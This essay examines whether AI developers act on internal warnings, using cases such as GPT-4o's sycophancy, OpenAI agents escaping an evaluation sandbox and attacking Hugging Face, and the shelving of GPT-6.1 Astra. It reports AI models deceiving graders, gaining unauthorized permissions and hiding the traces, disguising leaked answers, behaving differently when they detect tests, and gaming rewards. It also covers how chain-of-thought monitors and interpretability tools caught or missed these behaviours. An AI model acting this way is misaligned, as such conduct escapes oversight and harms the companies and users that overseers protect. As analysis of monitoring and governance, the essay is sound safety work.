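The favourable evidence was less reliable than it looked. During training, OpenAI had started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which it believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial then judged the model partly by how often users gave it a thumbs-up. That measure was unlikely to reveal sycophancy in a model that had learned to seek users' approval, so the launch committee needed one that didn't depend on approval.

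That measurement didn't require new science. Georgetown Law points to public datasets for testing sycophancy, which any developer could run as an ordinary behavioural evaluation. OpenAI needed to decide to include a sycophancy test in every launch review, and it did so only after the rollback.

### Six weeks of signals before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed a series of decisions to continue testing, rather than a decision to launch. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to measure the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains a chronology detailed enough to classify each signal.

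Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting online. Some employees certainly knew, but there is no public evidence that the warning reached anyone who could stop the work, so it probably wasn't escalated.

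On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

If those staff had the authority to stop it, they overrode a warning. If the decision belonged to somebody more senior, that person may have heard only that there was no need to act, or heard nothing. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides whether to pause work after a model misbehaves, which suggests that responsibility was unclear at the time. The evidence available to the on-call staff also made the incident look less serious than it was. Agents had gained administrator access to an internal file service the day before, but nobody discovered this until July.

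Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents made the file service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found the administrator-level intrusion. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

OpenAI responded to this warning by repairing the software, but it left the agents' behaviour largely unexamined. According to its report, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had linked suspicious activity to the message board eight days earlier. This is the clearest unescalated warning in the episode, because some employees knew the relevant fact while the leaders deciding how to respond did not grasp it. NASA's senior officials were in a similar position before the Challenger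 launch.

During the attack on Hugging Face itself, the warning signal was missing. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI remained unaware for about a week. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own systems, and by the following day they had evidence that their agents might be the intruder.

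OpenAI also had records that would have revealed the danger if anyone had studied them in time. Its researchers later reviewed the models' written reasoning from training and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply. The test itself also contained a clue. ExploitGym's creators suspected that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

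### The monitor that wasn't running

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is its strongest evidence that detection was the problem. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the automated graders in the reasoning that such a monitor would read, and they made little effort to avoid human reviewers.

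Still, OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, so detecting the attack is an easy test. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had not seen. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a system that paged staff about every unusual session would have caught the attack too.

An extra day would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The first breach of Hugging Face's systems came two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the first sighting in May, so OpenAI's staff already had time to act. The monitor might have helped by giving them more convincing evidence, such as an agent's own statement that it was acting outside its task. Otherwise, its value would have depended on something like the 30-minute rule, which OpenAI adopted only afterwards.

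OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitoring, but mostly on its employees' coding agents. The company had to decide to extend it to research and testing, and to pay for the computing power. Interpretability research might have produced a second way to spot the danger, but OpenAI could have detected this attack sooner by using its existing monitoring more widely.

The reason the staff let the June evaluation continue is harder to establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have misread the evidence, lacked the authority to act on it, or worried about delaying an important test. Better tools would help with a misreading, while a lack of authority or a fear of delay would call for changes in how the company is run. The outside reviewers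 could not settle this because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

### Two employees write to the executives

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times in September 2026. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's reprint of the story, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said the company added no security measures.

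On this account, executives with the power to act received a specific warning and gave a commercial reason for rejecting it. This case comes closest to a plainly overridden warning, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the June alert. The employees are anonymous, and the story quotes little of the messages the reporters saw. Readers cannot tell what evidence the employees supplied, so the warning may also have been weak.

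Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said that OpenAI had slowed some of its development. In the story, he neither confirms nor denies the exchange with the executives. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the story discloses. The lawsuit is a reason to want the full e-mails, but it hardly justifies dismissing messages that the paper's reporters saw.

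The e-mails also affect how to classify the events of July. The employees were warning about OpenAI's ability to detect danger before any particular danger had come to light. If executives refuse to pay for monitoring, the next danger is more likely to go unnoticed, and investigators who look only at that danger will record a missing signal. In the earlier model, this means that a low response rate at one time lowers the detection rate later. Someone who classified the July attack as purely a failure of detection might spend money on inventing new detectors, when employees had reportedly already been asking the company to make better use of monitoring. The connection is uncertain, because the story doesn't establish that the employees wanted the kind of monitoring that OpenAI later credited, or that it would have covered ExploitGym.

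Outsiders also had trouble getting through to OpenAI. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said that the report languished in the official programme for such flaws until he contacted OpenAI's head of security and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the problem. The security company Hacktron said that OpenAI first objected to how its researchers had demonstrated a break-in, though OpenAI's head of security later apologized and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

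These flaws concerned the security of OpenAI's products and internal systems, not the behaviour of its models, so they aren't direct evidence about launch decisions. Pusateri said the company acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. Wardle's experience suggests it acted quickly once the right people knew. Even when a company has a formal reporting channel, a warning can go unaddressed until somebody with a friend inside the company passes it on.

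### Bing as an older example

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days it had insulted and threatened some of them, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations. People who worry about AI companies often cite Bing as an early example of a rushed launch.

Whether Microsoft also ignored a warning depends on what its earlier testing had shown. If testers had held only short, polite conversations, they might never have provoked the chatbot's hostility, and there would have been no warning to ignore. If a trial user had complained about the hostility but the complaint stayed with customer support, the warning never reached the executives who approved the release. If those executives had read transcripts of the hostility before approving the release, they overrode a warning. The chatbot's behaviour after release is consistent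 with all three possibilities, so it gives no reason on its own to prefer governance reform to better testing.

### A launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI acted on a warning in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

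The safety team could compare the new model with the old one. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, mentioned these evaluations but did not publicly name them. The model had improved in other respects, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes progress on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. A persistent model is more useful, but it may also be more inclined to go beyond what its user has authorized. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain described the decision as a trade-off.

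OpenAI had faced a similar trade-off with GPT-4o, which users liked and some testers didn't. The company launched in 2025, when the testers had only an impression, but held back in 2026, when the safety team had test results on specific behaviours. This fits the argument that executives respond to better evidence, but much else had changed by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had also committed to treating this sort of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Any of these changes could have made the executives more cautious.

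Press reports of OpenAI's decision to stop describe the model's behaviour in tests and don't mention interpretability. If they are complete, ordinary evaluations gave the company enough reason to stop. Outsiders can't tell whether it was right, because a company that heeds a warning never finds out exactly what would have happened otherwise.

OpenAI also responded to a smaller warning that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction and contacted a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. On 19 July they had taken about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the evaluations, and in June they hadn't stopped the evaluation at all. OpenAI therefore seems to have become more responsive, though these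 were different kinds of incident and the September response still took longer than its new rule intends. Its detection remained patchy, as a later review found other occasions when models had reached the internet unnoticed, DT Next reports.

### The cases side by side

The Hugging Face attack appears here as four entries, because people knew different things at each stage.

| Case | Who knew what | What they decided | Classification |
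|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | What Microsoft's testers had seen is the point in dispute | Microsoft released the chatbot, then limited conversations | Unclassified |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy | OpenAI launched, then restored the old version | Weak and overridden |
| Employee e-mails, months before July 2026 | Executives knew that two employees considered the monitoring inadequate | Testing continued on schedule | Overridden, by the employees' account |
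| Hugging Face, about 26 May 2026 | An internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | No known decision | Probably unescalated |
| Hugging Face, 27 June 2026 | On-call staff traced an alert to misbehaving agents, but didn't know about the administrator access | The evaluation continued | Weak, and either overridden or unescalated |
| Hugging Face, 5–7 July 2026 | Responders found the intrusion, but their leaders didn't grasp the role of the message board | OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing | Partly heeded, with an unescalated warning about the message board |
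| Hugging Face, 8–13 July 2026 | Nobody at OpenAI knew of the attack | None | Missing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The safety team had measured deception and unauthorized actions | OpenAI shelved the release | Heeded |

In both of the harmful incidents that can be classified, GPT-4o and Hugging Face, somebody at OpenAI had noticed something wrong beforehand, so the premise that companies fail to use the signals they have is correct for these two. There is much less evidence of executives studying clear proof of danger and launching anyway. Only the e-mails resemble that, and nobody has published the evidence that came with them. More often the warning was vague, or it never reached anyone who understood its importance.

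This affects the choice of remedy. A safety officer with a veto could have done little on 7 July without knowing about the message board. A sycophancy test might not have changed the outcome in April 2025 if its results could not delay the launch. For most of the failures in the table, the easiest remedies were routine: adding an available test to the launch process, running an existing monitor on more of the company's work, and making sure decision-makers hear what the first responders found.

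### What looks obvious afterwards

People who already knew the outcome made all of these classifications. When an investigator searches the records for signs of an attack that has already happened, the sighting in May and the alert in June stand out. For the staff on duty, the alert was one event on a research network where many agents were doing strange things, some of them intended because the test was about hacking.

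News coverage can exaggerate the effect. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, turns this into a claim about prevention. An early response does not guarantee prevention. OpenAI responded on 5 July, six days before the first breach of Hugging Face's systems, but the response failed because it addressed the wrong problem.

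Hindsight can distort judgements about ignored warnings. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, of which ten are harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about six of the harmful ones and 27 of the harmless ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has an 18% chance of being harmful (6 out of 33). Anyone who studies only the harmful launches will find that testers were uneasy about 60% of them, and may conclude that the company keeps ignoring good advice. Following that advice every time would mean holding back 27 harmless updates to stop six harmful ones. That could be worth doing, depending on the harm, but information about the failures alone is not enough to decide.

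The same problem affects the GPT-4o case. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It hasn't said how often testers felt an update was slightly off but users didn't complain after its release. If this happened with most updates, the decision to launch seems to have been reasonable at the time, even though it turned out badly. If the testers had never objected before, it looks careless.

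### Which failures become public

The public hears mostly about decisions that went wrong. When an engineer reports a fault and a colleague fixes it, the company has no reason to announce it. GPT-6.1 Astra became known partly because OpenAI was expected to release it within weeks and the company's head of safety systems spoke to a newspaper. No developer publishes the number of warnings its staff raise in a year, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them OpenAI acts on.

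Warnings that companies disregard can become public because the people who raised them may eventually talk. In 2024, for example, nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly accused the company of recklessness and secrecy, NZ Herald reported. Accusations and leaks like these further skew any count of known cases towards ignored warnings, because people can't speak out about dangers that nobody noticed.

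Selection can also work the other way, making ignored warnings look like missing ones. When OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, the warnings seemed to have been missing, since the company had spent a week unaware of what its agents were doing. The unheeded warnings became known only when OpenAI published its chronology in August and reporters described the e-mails in September. An incident that nobody investigates in depth may stay classified as a missing warning because the ignored memo has not been made public.

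Whether warnings were missing in most cases depends heavily on which incidents one includes. DT Next also reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. Taken at face value, this adds three companies where warnings were missing to two OpenAI incidents in which somebody had noticed a problem, so missing warnings become the majority. That could change back if investigators found that employees at the other three companies had raised concerns.

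So few cases would prove little even if they were a random sample. If half of all incidents involved an unheeded warning, two incidents chosen at random would both involve one a quarter of the time. Under the earlier model, response is the better investment when failures with unheeded warnings outnumber those with missing signals, but too few cases are known to tell whether they do. That would require a much larger count of incidents that doesn't depend on leaks and disasters.

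### What a fair count would need

A fair count would start with every warning raised in a given period, including those that turned out to be groundless. Somebody would have to record each warning when it was raised, because staff would otherwise tend to remember the ones that proved right.

Each entry would need enough detail to distinguish the four kinds of failure. Georgetown Law's questions about GPT-4o are a good starting point: what the company knew about sycophancy beforehand, who authorized the release, what threshold the update had to meet, what internal reports existed, and what the company did about them. Entries could also record the date each person learned of the warning and whether that person had the power to stop the work. With that information, a reader could establish in minutes whether the June alert was overridden or never escalated.

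Reviewers should then classify the warnings without knowing what happened next. They could receive the files from 20 launches, some of which had gone badly, and judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. If they would also have approved the GPT-4o update, the main problem was the quality of the evidence. If they would have stopped it, the decision-makers or their incentives deserve more of the blame.

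Missing warnings are harder to count because nobody recorded them. A company could closely examine a random sample of test runs that produced no warning. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' past attempts at tasks, which shows that such searches are possible. Two teams searching separately could also estimate how many dangerous episodes both had missed. Suppose the first team finds 40 episodes, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's episodes, which suggests that it finds about half of all episodes. The total would then be about 60, of which the teams found 50 and missed about ten.

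Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two teams search independently. If both rely on the same written reasoning, they will miss the same misbehaviour that the reasoning doesn't mention, and they will underestimate the total. A team using interpretability tools would therefore be a useful second team, even if its tools were no better than the first team's.

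Researchers would also have to count the warnings that a company heeded and find out whether they were justified. They could keep testing a withheld model such as GPT-6.1 Astra in a secure setting to see whether the danger was real. Without this check, a company that stopped for every false alarm would appear to have an excellent response rate.

Even a good count would take time to become precise. If a company recorded 30 justified warnings and acted on 12, its estimated response rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 25% and 58%. Several companies using the same definitions would collect enough warnings for a useful estimate sooner. They could start with automated monitoring, which can record the time of each alert, and publish how many alerts staff received, how many proved false, and how often somebody stopped the work.

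Courts may force some of this information out first. Besides Alabama's subpoena, 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web. Those documents might explain why the June evaluation continued. But investigators who ask about one attack will mostly collect the warnings that preceded it and learn much less about how often OpenAI's staff raised similar alarms and stopped in time.

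## Does stronger evidence change decisions?

OpenAI's differing decisions on GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra only weakly support the idea that developers respond better to stronger evidence. If the response rate r stays the same as evidence improves, interpretability research can help only by detecting more dangers or reducing false alarms.

Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models, allow a better check because they often describe what researchers found inside a model as well as how it behaved. Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability by the decisions it changes, and they list Anthropic's analysis of Claude's activations during a 2025 safety audit among the field's concrete, tested successes. However, an audit can succeed in that sense without changing the decision to launch the model.

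### What Anthropic found, and what it released

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* contains more than 20 pages of interpretability work, much of it on whether the model could tell that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model's internal representation of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and was active when the model read a series of emails that researchers had written to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed representations like this one, the model talked about being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. A forum post, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, reports that misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

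The finding showed that a perfect behavioural score could overstate how well a model behaves, which the score alone could not have revealed. It didn't settle whether 8% was too high, because the scenarios were contrived and the researchers had altered the model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and there is no public sign that the finding delayed the release.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic attributes this largely to the model's hacking abilities. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. No rule forced the decision, since Anthropic says it did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The case shows a developer responding to strong evidence of danger at some commercial cost, but that evidence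 came from giving the model tasks and observing its behaviour.

Interpretability played a larger part in an earlier decision about the same model. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use a model widely, in this case Mythos Preview. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks, and in one they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The reviewers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

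The review missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only when Anthropic monitored the model in real work. It was hard to imitate very long sessions in automated tests, and the behaviour was too rare to show up in the sessions that reviewers could examine in a day. Looking inside the model doesn't remove that problem, because researchers can only read a model's activations while it is doing something, and they may find nothing if nobody puts it in the situation that provokes the fault.

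Anthropic's tools helped to interpret the incidents after it had caught them. In one, an early version of the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked figure with a widened margin of error, so that the figure's accuracy wouldn't look suspicious.

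In another incident, the model gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have and set up its exploit to delete itself afterwards. It left a comment in the code claiming that the deletion would keep later file comparisons tidy. An investigator reading only the code might have accepted that explanation, but a tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step. The tool can produce false details, so Anthropic puts more trust in a concept that recurs across several readings than in a single phrase.

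Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times with such behaviour in mind and found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version. In a separate risk assessment, it judged that the rare concealment by earlier versions did not imply a significantly higher risk of serious harm. It also advised its partners against using the model where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage. The internal readings supported these decisions, but the incidents alone would have justified them.

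### Why internal readings leave room for argument

For some features in Mythos Preview, a launch committee can't assume that a higher reading means more danger. In one session, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. Anthropic's researchers replayed the session and amplified a feature that represented unsafe and risky code. The model became less likely to search for the credentials, because it more often recognized the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model didn't consider searching and used ordinary means to do the task. In some other settings, a moderate increase encouraged misbehaviour and a larger one prevented it.

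A strong reading on this feature could therefore come from a model that is about to do something dangerous or from one that is about to refuse. An executive who wanted to launch could fairly point this out, and the researchers would need more experiments to answer the objection.

Measurements of evaluation awareness also leave room for different conclusions. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic considered this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, for it to understand the model's behaviour reasonably well. A more cautious reader could point out that such awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns during these tests but in only about 0.3% of its turns in a sample of real coding work, so the model could often tell tests from real work. Two methods of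 measuring this awareness also agreed only weakly.

A further experiment supported Anthropic's reading. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested, its misbehaviour rose moderately but stayed below that of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without such suppression. This useful evidence made release easier to defend. Better interpretability tools will often have the same effect, as they should if the model really is safer, so anyone who expects interpretability mainly to slow developers down may be disappointed.

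Later cases are much the same. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, although suppressing the model's awareness of tests reportedly raised its deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any previous generation. The company reportedly called this "moderately concerning", which may have been a fair description of the risk. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to a developer overriding an internal warning. In June, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use. It treated this as a trend to watch and released the model.

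No internal finding is publicly known to have stopped a release on its own. Such findings may still have an effect, because a company that uses one to fix a model before the launch meeting doesn't need to cancel the release. Most findings so far have been ambiguous or already visible in the model's behaviour. No developer has published one as alarming as, say, a stable hidden plan to harm its users, so nobody knows how executives would react to such a finding.

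Sometimes a developer doesn't have the evidence when it decides to release a model. In the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing its hacking skills. Anthropic later investigated and concluded that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The model was later found to do unusually badly on tests of the specific faults involved, such as biased reasoning and recklessness. Improving r would not have helped before those results existed.

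### Three days of training

Internal findings have had more influence during training, when changing course is easier. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating, then flagged any transcript that activated one of these features more strongly than 99% of a reference set did. At that threshold, each feature would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts that resembled the reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People then examined the most worrying groups.

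In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise had left it without a tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, and a grader that checked only the result would have approved it. But a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model considered the workaround, and rewarding the workaround might have taught the model to ignore restrictions in other tasks. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring uncovered. Those fixes probably meet Orgad and colleagues' standard, since a bug that still produces valid solutions is easy to overlook.

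Problems visible in the model's output prompted Anthropic's most expensive known correction to that training run. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning, resumed from an earlier checkpoint and changed the training exercises. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's account of the decision doesn't mention examining the model's internals.

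Noticing strange notes in a model's replies is similar to feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off, but Anthropic's staff could name the fault and show examples of it. They also had a likely explanation, which was that some exercises mentioned a reviewer and the model had carried the habit over to the rest. The fix took three days and no announced launch was at stake, so C in the earlier formula was small and the warning needed less evidence behind it. Anthropic may have responded because the warning was specific and easy to act on, in which case a more sophisticated instrument would have added little.

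An experiment suggests the three days were well spent. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 exercises that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems to get a good score. The model had done nothing as bad before this training. The experiment deliberately used a high concentration of flawed exercises, so it exaggerates the effect that three more days of ordinary training would have had.

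Simple methods also worked well for explaining faults. Anthropic's researchers tried to find out why training had made Mythos Preview more inclined to cheat and overreach, but they had difficulty tracing the change to particular internal representations. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in the bad behaviour. A manager can easily check such evidence and see which training exercise needs fixing.

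### A sycophancy score for GPT-4o

Suppose OpenAI had been able to measure sycophancy inside GPT-4o in April 2025. After each update, its researchers score the model's position along a persona vector for sycophancy. No earlier update moved the score by more than 0.3, but the April update raises it by 1.4. The user trials and automated evaluations still look good, and there is no rule for how to respond to such a rise.

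OpenAI might have held the update back if it had had a sycophancy score, because the decision may already have been close. The decision-makers had discussed withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, which didn't identify the problem. A score would have identified it. The best argument for launching was the high ratings from trial users, which had seemed to outweigh the testers' unease. But a sycophantic model could be expected to get high ratings, so with a score showing sycophancy, those ratings would have begun to support the testers' concerns.

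Invented figures show how much difference this could make. In the earlier example, testers felt uneasy about six harmful updates and 27 harmless ones, which implied an 18% chance of harm. Suppose the sycophancy score flags 80% of harmful updates and 10% of harmless ones, whatever the testers think. On average, the testers and the score would both flag about 4.8 harmful updates and 2.7 harmless ones, so an update flagged by both would have a 64% chance of being harmful. If only the testers were uneasy, the chance would fall to about 5%. A committee that ignores an 18% risk may well act on a 64% risk, and it could launch with more confidence when the score was normal.

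But the committee would have known these percentages only if somebody had tracked the score over many updates and recorded which ones turned out badly. OpenAI had made only about five major updates of this kind. With so short a record, the committee could have seen that 1.4 was high but couldn't have been sure what it meant. A supporter of the launch could have said that the direction measured warmth as well as flattery, and that the update was meant to change the model's personality. Researchers could have tested that objection, but probably not in the last days before a launch, and the burden of proof would have been on them.

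OpenAI's practice at the time also suggests that the score might have changed nothing. Its existing measurements of hallucination and deception could not block a launch, and staff discussions of sycophancy had not produced a launch test. Without a rule requiring action on a new score, OpenAI would probably have noted it and set it aside because users were happy.

The measurement would probably have been enough to delay the update by a few days, but not to cancel it. The score would have been most useful for showing people which answers to read. If somebody had used the delay to read the highest-scoring answers, it could still have been decisive, because a committee that could dispute the meaning of 1.4 would have had trouble defending a chatbot that congratulates somebody for stopping their medication.

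Even a modest rule would have made this outcome much more likely. OpenAI could have decided in advance that if an update raised the score by more than any previous update had, someone outside the product team would read 100 of the affected answers before launch. Nobody would need to know how much sycophancy is too much to follow that rule.

### When doctors override alerts

Hospitals have far more experience with people ignoring formal warnings. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high. The doctor can usually override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of these systems and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden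 Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%.

These figures don't measure r directly, because r counts only warnings about real dangers, and doctors are often right to override. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode about 53%. Expert reviewers judged a sample of these overrides and found about 53% appropriate.

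If the sample is representative, clinicians accepted 47 of every 100 alerts, overrode 28 correctly and overrode 25 wrongly. If all 47 accepted alerts were justified, clinicians heeded 47 of 72 justified warnings, or 65%. The raw acceptance rate of 47% would then understate how responsive they were to justified warnings.

The averages combine very different types of alert. Nanji and colleagues found that 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 12% of overrides of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Clinicians overrode more than three-quarters of both types. They seem to have treated the kidney alerts, which were mostly valid, much like the allergy alerts, which mostly weren't, possibly because they had become used to dismissing invalid alerts. A developer that adds a detector with many false alarms could therefore make its staff less responsive to a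 good existing detector.

Some evidence suggests that people heed alerts more when software separates the serious ones from the rest. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital whose software sorted interaction alerts by severity with one whose software presented them all in the same way. Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% doesn't show that clinicians were persuaded, because the software there didn't let them continue with both drugs. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

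*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomized trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, against 13.5% in the comparison group, a far larger increase than sorting produced in the other study. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, cases that its designers had not allowed for.

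The comparison with medicine applies best to routine monitoring in AI companies, where staff also face a stream of automated alerts. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training exercises, but the company found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate, and evidence from medicine gives some support to both measures.

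The evidence from medical alerts carries over less well to launch decisions. A doctor may see many alerts in a day and learns to recognize the useless ones, while a launch committee meets rarely and discusses each warning at length, so fatigue is a smaller problem. But commercial pressure is a larger problem for the committee. A doctor who overrides an alert usually gains only a little time, and often has information about the patient that the software lacks. Executives may also know more than the person who raised the warning, but they have revenue and a lead over rivals to protect. Better-targeted evidence can help a busy doctor who wants to make the right decision, but it will probably do less to sway an executive who has a commercial reason to dismiss it.

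## Do commitments and outside checks hold under pressure?

Advocates of governance reform rely on company commitments, outside evaluators and laws to restrain executives who have commercial reasons to dismiss a warning. All of these have to work when complying is expensive, and the conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 offers some early evidence of whether they do.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

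Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and matched each level to the capabilities that required it. If a model's capabilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

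Anthropic says its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertain findings were a weak argument for other companies or governments to act.

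Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which is "currently not possible" according to a RAND report. Governments had moved slowly, too. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. It could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

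Admitting this openly was better than keeping a promise in name only, and GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. The old policy had also pushed Anthropic to develop stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, which the company activated in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. But the sequence is discouraging for anyone who relies on voluntary commitments, because Anthropic kept this one while it was affordable and rewrote it before it became very expensive.

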